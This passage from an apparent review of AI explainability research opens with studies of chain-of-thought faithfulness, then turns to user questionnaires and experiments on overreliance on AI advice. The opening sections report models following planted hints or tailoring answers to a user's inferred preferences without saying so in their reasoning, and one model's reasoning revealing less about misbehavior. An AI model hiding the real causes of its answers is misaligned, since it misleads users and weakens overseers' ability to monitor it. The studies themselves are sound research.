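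Young used the same six types of hint on 12 models whose weights are public, some released in 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with a hint toward a wrong option. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favored the option, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that someone had obtained it from the answer key without permission. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The reasoning acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but the model's supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

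These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its 2025 figure, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The rates also depend on the scoring method. One AI judge counted 53.9% of the chains as acknowledging the professor hint, while a procedure that began with a keyword search counted 97.3%. The judge's standard was stricter because it required the reasoning to depend on the hint, not just mention it.

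People often read only the final answer, which usually reveals much less than the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its chains of thought and 0% of its final answers.

Hints in real use may be harder to notice than a sentence about a professor. A bank's AI assistant might search a loan officer's emails, find that he dislikes lending to restaurants, and write a recommendation to suit him. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested this type of influence on 15 models with public weights, several from 2026. They gave each model evidence of a person's preferences, such as political leanings, and checked whether its reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to them.

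All 15 models stated that decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when they read a summary. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models but widened it in four. There is less evidence on the leading closed models, but the post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehavior than those of earlier models.

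### Is an omission unfaithful?

A short paragraph can't list everything that affected an answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. They gave three small language models hinted questions, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the usual test. In many settings, replacing the failed chains with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers, so the written reasoning had affected those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

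The models also answered each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

I'd be cautious about taking comfort from the 90%, because a user normally reads one chain, not sixteen. Knowing that the reasoning affected the answer doesn't help the reader much either. A model told that a professor prefers option B may write an argument for B and then choose B because of that argument. The argument is a real cause of the answer, but the reader doesn't learn that the professor's preference led the model to argue for B.

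Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, found that users trusted a model more when they saw explanations that matched its outputs but left out inputs people would object to. Comparing the explanations' predictions with the model's outputs would not have revealed these omissions.

### Testing explanations by their predictions

Planted hints cover only causes that researchers thought of beforehand. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of mistakes that arose without any planting. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B described a short computer function:

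$$\text{randomNum}(\text{max}, \text{min}) = \lfloor \text{random} \times \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min}$$

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. One possible explanation is that the names "max" and "min" misled it. If so, neutral names should prevent the mistake. When an AI agent replaced them with "a" and "b" and ran Gemma again, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

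Karvonen and colleagues repeated this process on thousands of behaviors, with the agent proposing causes and editing prompts to test them. They used the results to evaluate three tools that read a model's internal activity. Another AI system predicted which edits would change the model's behavior, and it did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The tools' output almost always described both the feature that the edit targeted and the behavior, but seldom connected them. One tool that writes descriptions in prose explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

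Experiments like these show which parts of the prompt affected the answer, but not whether the model's explanation draws on the process that produced the answer or is a plausible reason generated afterwards.

### When a stated reason draws on the real one

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets out what it would take to tell these apart. The experiments begin with a known cause: a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made Qwen3-8B 65 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but only 6.4% of the model's later explanations attributed the answer to the expert. The effect was about as large in two smaller models, and fewer than 2% of their explanations attributed the answer to the expert.

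When an explanation doesn't mention the expert's opinion, the model may or may not have used that opinion to produce the explanation. To find out, a researcher has to change the model's internal representation of the opinion, keep the answer fixed, and see whether the explanation changes.

Eftekharizadeh could use the internal activity of all three models to recover almost perfectly which option the expert had named, but information can be present without affecting anything. Even if editing that activity changes the explanation, the change is weak evidence, since disturbing a network almost anywhere may change what it writes. To show that the information matters, the edit has to have a clearly larger effect than a control edit of similar size that carries no information about the expert's choice.

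In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the trace of the expert's opinion shifted the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation by a small but measurable amount, about 0.28% of the shift from changing the opinion itself. A random edit had less effect. But when Eftekharizadeh built a control edit in the same way from scrambled records of which option the expert had named, it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the shift therefore could not count as evidence that the explanation used the expert's opinion.

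None of the three models met the standard. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, met it on one measure, but the real edits were roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits, which might explain the result. Another weakness of the design is that changing the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments did not establish a causal connection, since the explanation might draw on the opinion in a way they did not test.

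### Using an unfaithful explanation to check the answer

A user may not need to know how a system reached its answer. Someone checking a mathematical proof can follow each step without knowing how the author found it. Similarly, a correct calculation of the range of randomNum is useful even if the language model reached its answer another way, because a programmer can repeat the arithmetic. If a written rationale says that a loan applicant missed two payments, the officer can look up the payments. For this to work, the rationale must be true of the applicant but not necessarily of the system.

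This defense is strongest when the user can verify the stated reasons and those reasons are enough to settle the answer. It is weaker when the user wants to know whether the system was fair. The system may have refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, even if she did miss the two payments cited in the explanation. The officer would confirm the missed payments and find nothing wrong.

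It also assumes that the officer makes the check. She might read about the missed payments and look up the account, or she might find the reason plausible and refuse the loan. We can't find out which she will do by testing only the software.

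## Questionnaires: what users say about explanations

The easiest way to find out how an explanation affects its readers is to ask them. Researchers usually ask people to rate a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This takes a few minutes, costs almost nothing and works for any kind of explanation.

### The System Causability Scale

In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) introduced a ten-statement questionnaire to measure causability. They wanted a quick way to judge whether an explanation, or the interface that presents it, suits its purpose.

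To illustrate the scale, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital used it to rate the Framingham Risk Tool. The tool estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from sex, age, smoking, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure and treatment for high blood pressure.

| Statement, in paraphrase | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|
| 1. The data covered all the relevant known causes in enough detail | 3 |
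| 2. The explanations made sense to me in my work | 5 |
| 3. I could get more or less detail when I wanted it | 5 |
| 4. I could understand the explanations without help | 5 |
| 5. The explanations improved my grasp of cause and effect | 5 |
| 6. I could use the explanations with what I already know | 3 |
| 7. The explanations were consistent with one another | 5 |
| 8. Most people would soon learn to understand them | 3 |
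| 9. I didn't need other references, such as medical guidelines | 4 |
| 10. I got the explanations promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. The doctor's ratings add up to 43, so the tool scored 0.86.

Only statements 1 and 5 mention causes. A user who strongly disagreed with both, and strongly agreed with the other eight, would still give a score of 0.84. A high score can therefore come almost entirely from explanations being clear, fast and convenient.

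An explanation can also score highly on the causability scale because respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. Holzinger and colleagues adapted the scale from the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke created in 1986. Brooke alternated favorable statements with unfavorable ones, such as that the system is needlessly complex. Someone who answers "agree" to every statement on Brooke's scale gives a score of 50 out of 100, because the answers cancel out. All ten statements on the causability scale are favorable, so the same person would give a score of 0.80.

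### Full marks for causality

The doctor gave the Framingham tool 5 out of 5 for help in understanding cause and effect. But the tool predicts risk, and a factor can predict risk without affecting it. For example, people with more HDL, often called "good" cholesterol, tend to have less heart disease, so entering a higher HDL level lowers the tool's risk estimate. Yet people born with gene variants that raise HDL do not consistently have fewer heart attacks, and in several large trials, drugs that raised HDL did not prevent them.

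A doctor who believes that raising a patient's HDL will protect the heart and a doctor who knows about the failed drugs could both give statement 5 full marks. The scale can't distinguish them because none of its questions has a right answer. The Framingham doctor may also have meant only that the tool made clear which inputs had raised the estimate, and that could be true.

Holzinger and colleagues do not discuss HDL. They included one doctor's ratings only to show how the scale works, and that doctor was neutral on whether the data covered the relevant causes. Still, *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, a survey of the field, cautions that measuring how causal an explanation seems may not help with medical decisions, which require knowing what would happen after an intervention.

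### Later uses and checks of the scale

Researchers have since used the scale for quite different systems. *APOLLO* (2024) used it to assess explanations in warnings about phishing emails, and *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations* used it for a tool that predicts the course of tongue cancer.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) used it in two experiments in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Their systems first predict concepts that people have names for, then use these to reach an answer. One system predicted clinical signs from photographs of skin before predicting whether a growth was malignant. The other predicted the total in a blackjack player's hand from the cards before suggesting a move. The explanation was the list of predicted concepts.

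The 12 dermatology experts gave the skin system's explanations an average score of 0.68. Among the 104 non-professional blackjack players, those who saw an accurate system's concepts gave 0.78. But players who saw the same system's suggestions without explanations gave 0.74, presumably rating the suggestions or the game as a whole.

Furby and colleagues think the scores may be close because each player saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with. The two groups differed somewhat more on the statement about causality, with average ratings of 3.62 and 3.15. The players who saw concepts also chose the best move more often, 91.0% of the time compared with 84.6%, an improvement that would be hard to predict from the 0.04 difference on the scale.

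It is hard to say whether any of these scores is good. Furby and colleagues treat 0.68 as average, but that figure appears to come from the usability scale, where the average is 68 out of 100. Holzinger and colleagues give no average for their causability scale, and the same answers produce different scores on the two scales. Someone who answers every statement neutrally gets 50 on the usability scale and 0.60 on the causability scale. Answers just favorable enough for a 68 on the usability scale would produce a causability score of about 0.74. If the usability average applied to the causability scale at all, the experts' 0.68 would be below average, and the players without explanations would be exactly average.

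Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the scale into Italian and asked 15 experts whether each statement was necessary. If n of the N experts call a statement necessary, its content validity ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls a statement necessary and 0 if half do. Attanasio and Mortezapour required a ratio of at least 0.49. They dropped statement 8, about how quickly most people would learn to understand the explanations, because its ratio was only 0.08. The Italian version therefore has nine statements and a maximum score of 45 points.

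The statement about understanding causality had the lowest ratio of the nine that were kept, at 0.55. That ratio isn't possible if all 15 experts answered. If 11 of them call a statement necessary, the ratio is 0.47, which is too low to keep it, and if 12 do, the ratio is 0.60. So the statement closest to the scale's purpose passed only narrowly, and might not have passed at all.

Five students then thought aloud while filling in the questionnaire, which led to minor changes. This shows that Italian speakers can understand the statements, but not that people with high scores understand causes better than people with low ones. Attanasio and Mortezapour leave the scale's reliability over time to future studies. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) makes the more general criticism that the causability scale and the usability scale it is based on put brevity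 ahead of validity (whether a scale measures what it is supposed to measure).

### Does causability lead to trust?

*The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance* (Shin, 2021) links causability, meaning how far users can understand explanations, to trust in services such as news recommendation. In Shin's model, causability comes before explainability, and both affect how well users think the service performs and how much they trust it. Shin concludes that explaining why a service recommends certain articles generates trust, while causability gives users "emotional confidence". Causability in this sense is closer to clarity than to knowledge of causes, and an explanation can be clear but wrong.

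A model like this has arrows from one rating to another, but correlations between ratings don't determine which way the arrows point. Users may trust a news app because its explanations are clear. They may also find the explanations clear because they already trust the app and don't look for faults. Or they may like the app and rate everything about it highly.

How much users like an app can by itself produce a large correlation between their ratings of clarity and trust. Suppose liking accounts for half of the variation in each rating, and the rest of each is unrelated to anything else. The two ratings will then have a correlation of 0.5, although neither affects the other. Asking more users would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show what causes the correlation.

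An experiment can establish the direction of cause and effect by showing explanations to some people and withholding them from others. *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021) did this with 40 people who used a public transport assistant in virtual reality. Those who saw explanations reported significantly more trust on a questionnaire, but they did not show significantly more trust in their behavior. With 40 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in behavior, but it supports the claim that explanations raise stated trust. The ratings also partly reflected people's general attitudes, since those inclined to trust technology reported more trust in the assistant.

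### Explanations with nothing in them

If explanations raise trust by giving people useful information, then explanations without information shouldn't raise it. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an idea from an older experiment, in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library copier to let them go first. When the request was for just a few copies, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, and 94% agreed if they heard that the person was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if they heard the uninformative reason "because I have to make copies".

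Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a phone app that recommended meals and asked them to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. The other ten saw fuller explanations, which described calculations of calories and nutritional values and stated how certain the system was.

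Nine of the ten people with empty explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did all ten with fuller explanations but only two with none. Eight of those with empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, even though they had learned nothing about it. Only six of those with fuller explanations felt the same. Fuller explanations did produce stronger trust, with six people strongly agreeing that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three who had empty explanations.

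The explanations also seem to have affected choices. The mother disliked salad, but the app recommended it for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The four who saw empty explanations said they wanted the best result for her and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes. In this experiment, choices changed in the same direction as the ratings, and neither depended much on what the explanations contained.

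With ten people in each group, the salad result is weak evidence. If explanations had no effect, a split of zero and four in either direction would still happen about 9% of the time. All the participants also had a background in information technology. The result is more troubling, though, because the app had no working recommender. It showed meals that Eiband and colleagues had chosen in advance, so even the fuller explanations, which people trusted most, described calculations that never took place.

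Empty or poor explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people judged whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how it worked. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. These results may differ from those for the diet app because people have their own opinions about songs and can see what is in a picture, so they notice a bad reason, while the app's users had little to check the explanations against.

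Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers include empty explanations as a comparison. If real explanations raise trust no more than empty ones, the increase doesn't come from the explanations' content.

### Trusting the less helpful explanation

Designers often collect ratings to compare two designs, but the ratings can lead them to choose the worse one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people decide whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI gave recommendations, 75% of which were right. It explained some by listing the ingredients it had recognized and others by showing four plates it classed as similar.

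Of the 102 people in the analysis, 65 saw both types of explanation. They trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, rating it 3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.44 for similar plates, and 63% preferred it. Their decisions told a different story:

| | Ingredient lists | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
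| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

The small difference when the AI was right could easily be due to chance, but the difference when it was wrong was statistically significant. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, four pictures of fries made the mistake easy to spot.

Overall accuracy was about the same for both types of explanation, because the AI was usually right. The formula based on agreement and recovery rates gives an accuracy of about 73% with ingredient lists and about 74% with similar plates. If people kept the same agreement and recovery rates with an AI that was right only half the time, accuracy would be about 65% and 71%. Choosing the explanation that users trusted more would therefore lower accuracy most when the AI was least accurate.

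Ratings matched accuracy more closely when people who saw explanations were compared with people who saw only recommendations. Those who saw explanations trusted the AI more (3.56 compared with 3.17) and gave more right answers (74% compared with 68%).

Users' preferences also depended on what they were doing. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 people to predict the AI's answers instead of making their own decisions. These people trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates, the opposite of the result above. So did most of a group of 11 who made their own decisions while thinking aloud. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking through each decision made people pay closer attention to the explanations. A loan officer might therefore rate an explanation differently in a research interview than during a busy workday.

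### Overrating one's own understanding

People often think they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people reading SHAP values.

Participants played private lenders on a website where individuals ask for loans. A table showed 16 loan requests, each with the system's estimate of the risk of default. Red shading marked details that had raised the estimate, and blue marked those that had lowered it. Participants could point to a cell to see by how much. They could also load new requests, or enter details for an imaginary borrower and see what the system predicted.

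Participants rated their understanding of the system from 1 to 7 at several points. A 4 meant they thought they knew which details mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew how much each detail mattered and how the details interacted. Between ratings, they wrote an explanation of how the system behaved and took an eight-question test. In six questions they predicted the system's estimate for a borrower, and in the other two they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest estimate.

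| Average rating of own understanding | Online (107 people) | With a moderator (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing an explanation | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The moderated group spent more than twice as long exploring the table but did only slightly better, averaging 2.85. People had learned something, but far less than their ratings implied. They didn't notice this while taking the test. The online group's average rating fell sharply only after they saw their results, to below its level before they had seen any explanations.

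This doesn't prove that the SHAP values failed to help. Nobody took the test before seeing them, so we can't compare how much people's confidence grew with how much their knowledge grew. Some participants may also have become too pessimistic after a bad result. But a researcher who had stopped after the second rating would have reported that SHAP values significantly improved understanding, without learning that the same people would get most of the test wrong.

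### What ratings are good for

Some questions about an explanation are about the user's experience. Doctors, for example, are the best authority on whether they find an explanation slow, confusing or tiring to read. Buçinca and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and follow its advice. This matters because an explanation can't improve a decision if nobody reads it.

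Ratings can also reveal problems that an accuracy test would miss. In the study of the tongue cancer tool, 11 pathologists filled in the usability questionnaire as well as the causability scale. Ten of them found the tool easy to use, but only six said they would like to use it to manage cancer. A hospital about to buy the tool would want to know this and ask the other five for their reasons.

Ratings are also useful for asking users why they answered as they did. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, domain experts worked with an AI agent and filled in an adapted causability scale after each round. The researchers then used the answers to ask detailed questions about what the experts thought of the explanations. A rating of 2 for consistency is much more informative when the expert can point to the two explanations that seemed to conflict.

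Ratings of understanding are most useful alongside a test. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report from a seminar of researchers in the field, recommends measuring both what users think they understand and what they actually understand. The gap matters because overconfident users may rely on a system too much and underconfident users too little. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) takes this approach, using a six-statement scale to measure how predictable a system seems and examining how the ratings relate to whether people predict the system correctly.

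Researchers could do the same for causes. If they ask doctors whether the Framingham tool helped them understand cause and effect, they could also ask a question whose answer can be checked, such as "If a drug raised this patient's HDL and changed nothing else, would the patient be less likely to develop heart disease?"

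## Experiments on reliance with highlighted inputs, visible models and counterfactuals

To test whether users notice wrong recommendations, which ratings can't show, researchers give people decisions with known right answers and make sure some of the AI's advice is wrong.

In the standard design, researchers randomly assign each person to decide alone, with the AI's advice, or with the same advice and an explanation. Comparing people who decide alone with people who see both the advice and the explanation measures the combined effect of the two. Advice from a good enough AI will raise accuracy by itself, so only a comparison between the two groups that see advice isolates the effect of the explanation.

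Researchers then make this comparison separately for right and wrong advice. If an explanation helps people tell the two apart, they will accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. If it merely persuades them, they will accept more of both.

The AI's accuracy also matters. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight earlier experiments with explanations in which the AI would have done better without the people. In one, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an AI is so much more accurate than its users, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by making them follow the AI more often.

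### Visible weights and missed errors

Like the pneumonia graphs, the weights of a simple model are a faithful explanation of its predictions, so showing them to people is a good way to test whether faithful information helps people catch mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran this test in four experiments with 3,800 people.

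Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. They saw eight facts about each apartment and a linear model's prediction of its price. Some also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others knew only that a model had made the prediction. The model used just bathrooms and floor area for some participants and all eight facts for others. All groups saw the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behavior had to come from how the model was presented.

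In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model's errors were smaller than theirs.

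The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for how unusual that is, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction. People who could see the model's weights had the cause of the mistake on their screens, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't see the weights.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did people who saw the weights correct the error less? |
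|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they heard of the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with numbers, so they failed to notice the odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, people could also see their own guess of the model's prediction when they estimated the price. Those who knew the weights guessed higher, which may also have raised their estimates. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the effect remained, so the guesses can't be the only cause.

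The warning's effect is weaker evidence for overload than it seems. The warning told people that the apartment was unusual and asked them to take this into account, which would help anyone who hadn't done so, whatever the reason. The effect still suggests that warnings could be a simple remedy, since software can often detect unusual cases.

Having a model hurt people's estimates more here than seeing its weights did. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced, people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

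### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues wanted a fairer test of whether people and an AI can do better together than either does alone. They chose questions on which the two were about equally accurate, so people would gain little by following every AI recommendation. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each group.

Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For reviews, the main explanations used LIME to highlight the words that most influenced the AI's answer. For the logic questions, the explanations were short written arguments. The comparison group saw the AI's advice with a confidence score, such as 62.7%, so the experiment tested whether an explanation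 adds anything to the score.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. AI advice with a confidence score raised this to 89%, better than either the people or the AI alone. When highlighted words were added, accuracy was 88%. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the confidence score in any of the three tasks.

On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects nearly canceled out, leaving similar totals. The main experiment's hypotheses didn't include this pattern, but a smaller pilot with beer reviews had also produced it.

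Book reviews were an exception, because highlights improved accuracy by about 5% over the confidence score when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people usually judged correctly by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues think that participants who saw such obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less. So explanations don't always make wrong advice more persuasive, and their effect may depend on whether the user could have recognized the mistake anyway.

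Two attempts to improve the explanations also failed to raise accuracy. In the first, the interface added evidence for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed less often with the uncertain advice, but to be more accurate they also needed to know when their doubts were justified. In the second, one of the researchers chose the highlights by hand. For beer reviews, 53% of participants found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the automatic version, but their decisions were not significantly better.

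Participants' own accounts may help explain why. Bansal and colleagues asked them how they had used the AI and classified a sample of the answers. Among people who had seen explanations, 9% said they used them to read faster and only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Others may have checked without saying so, but the usual argument for explanations assumes that they are for checking.

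### Making people think first

An interface can push people to think before they accept advice. Psychologists call techniques that do this cognitive forcing functions, and doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with an AI. In the first, people answered before they saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

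The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options, then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity for each. In two ordinary versions of the interface, this information appeared immediately.

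| When the AI named the wrong ingredient | Information shown at once | Interfaces that prompted thought |
|---|---|---|
| Participant followed the AI | 64% | 48% |
| Participant chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% |
| Participant chose another wrong ingredient | 27% | 26% |

The interfaces that prompted people to think clearly reduced overreliance, but a lot remained. On the same questions, people without AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time.

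Over all questions, people chose the right ingredient about equally often, 56% of the time with the ordinary interfaces and 57% with the others. If the AI was right 75% of the time, the formula based on agreement and recovery rates implies that people's accuracy on the questions it got right must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. The other interfaces made people more skeptical of both right and wrong advice. Because right advice was three times as common, a small loss of accuracy on those questions offset most of the gain on the questions the AI got wrong.

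People also rated the interfaces that prompted thought as significantly more complex. Average ratings for these interfaces were slightly lower for trust (3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.91) and preference (3.62, compared with 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants who liked and trusted an interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

The drawback was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists measure with a questionnaire on "need for cognition". In the half of the sample with higher scores, interfaces that prompted thought cut the rate of following wrong advice from 77% to 57%, but people trusted these interfaces significantly less and liked them less. In the other half, neither the ratings nor overreliance (50% to 37%) fell significantly. A company that chose its interface based on the preferences of users with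 high scores could therefore pick the one that helps them least.

The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues shows that the timing of advice matters, but it had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether the explanation contributed anything once people were thinking. People may have read the explanation more carefully, or they may have formed their own opinion and stuck to it. The apartment experiments hint that forming an opinion first is useful by itself, since visible weights did no measurable harm when people had already estimated the prices.

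### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose how much to check by weighing the effort against the benefit of a right answer. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, the explanation gives people no new reason to check. It should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier. They therefore disagree that people are simply too lazy or too trusting for explanations to help, as the results above might suggest.

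They tested this in five studies, in which a total of 731 people solved mazes. Each maze had four exits, and the participant had to find the one with a path from the start. With four options, a person who guesses will agree with wrong advice only 25% of the time, compared with 50% in a yes-or-no task. A simulated AI recommended the right exit in 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people solved alone in pilot tests.

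The explanation was a highlighted path from the start of the maze to the exit the AI recommended. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In a large maze, checking the path for walls is far less work than searching for a route, but a small maze is easy to solve without the path.

The first study compared advice alone with advice plus a highlighted path. The estimates below are on a statistical model's scale and are not percentages. A positive number means the path reduced overreliance.

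| Maze | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The path clearly reduced overreliance only in hard mazes, where it also improved accuracy. It is less clear from the table whether the path helped more in hard mazes than in medium ones, because the intervals for the three sizes overlap. A later study with 114 new people found the same result for hard mazes.

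The effort of reading the explanation also mattered. Another 170 people saw the same kind of path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They followed wrong advice more often than people who saw the highlighted path, in both medium and hard mazes, and did no better than people without an explanation. The directions could reveal a mistake, but only if someone traced them through the maze step by step.

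Two other studies tested the argument's claim about benefits. In one, people followed wrong advice less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one. In the other, people gave up some of their pay for a useful explanation. They could earn 100 credits, worth ten cents at most, by solving a maze with advice alone, or earn fewer by solving it with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

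In the most striking but least certain result, nobody followed the wrong advice when the path turned blue after crossing a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and even if one person in ten would sometimes follow such advice, a group of 15 would contain no such person about 21% of the time. The blue line also showed people that the advice was wrong. If a system could detect that its path had crossed a wall, there would be no reason for it to recommend that exit.

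Vasconcelos and colleagues use their theory to explain earlier failures. They suggest that in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the reviews may have been too easy for an explanation to save much effort, while the arguments about logic questions were too hard to check. This is plausible, but they judged the effort after seeing the results. Before the mazes, they had tried a task in which people answered questions from Wikipedia passages with the answer highlighted. They saw no sign of a large effect and stopped early. Afterward, they concluded that even the long passages had been easy to skim. Because the theory can explain both success and failure this way, testing it requires measuring effort beforehand. Their method of asking how much pay people would give up for an explanation could provide that measure.

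### Checking the answer, not the reasoning

A highlighted path through a maze is an unusual explanation because it can prove the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, however the AI found it. Fok (2023) argues in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful for decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Describing the AI's reasoning isn't enough, and most tasks don't allow easy verification with any type of explanation.

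For example, a loan officer can confirm that an applicant's payments were late, which is the AI's reason for predicting a default. But no explanation could show that the applicant will default, because that hasn't happened yet.

Fok's argument fits most of the experiments. The weight of $350,000 per bathroom accurately described the model's calculation, but it didn't show people what the apartment was worth. Highlighted words in a beer review showed what had influenced the AI, but a review can contain praise and still be negative overall, so people had to read the rest to be sure.

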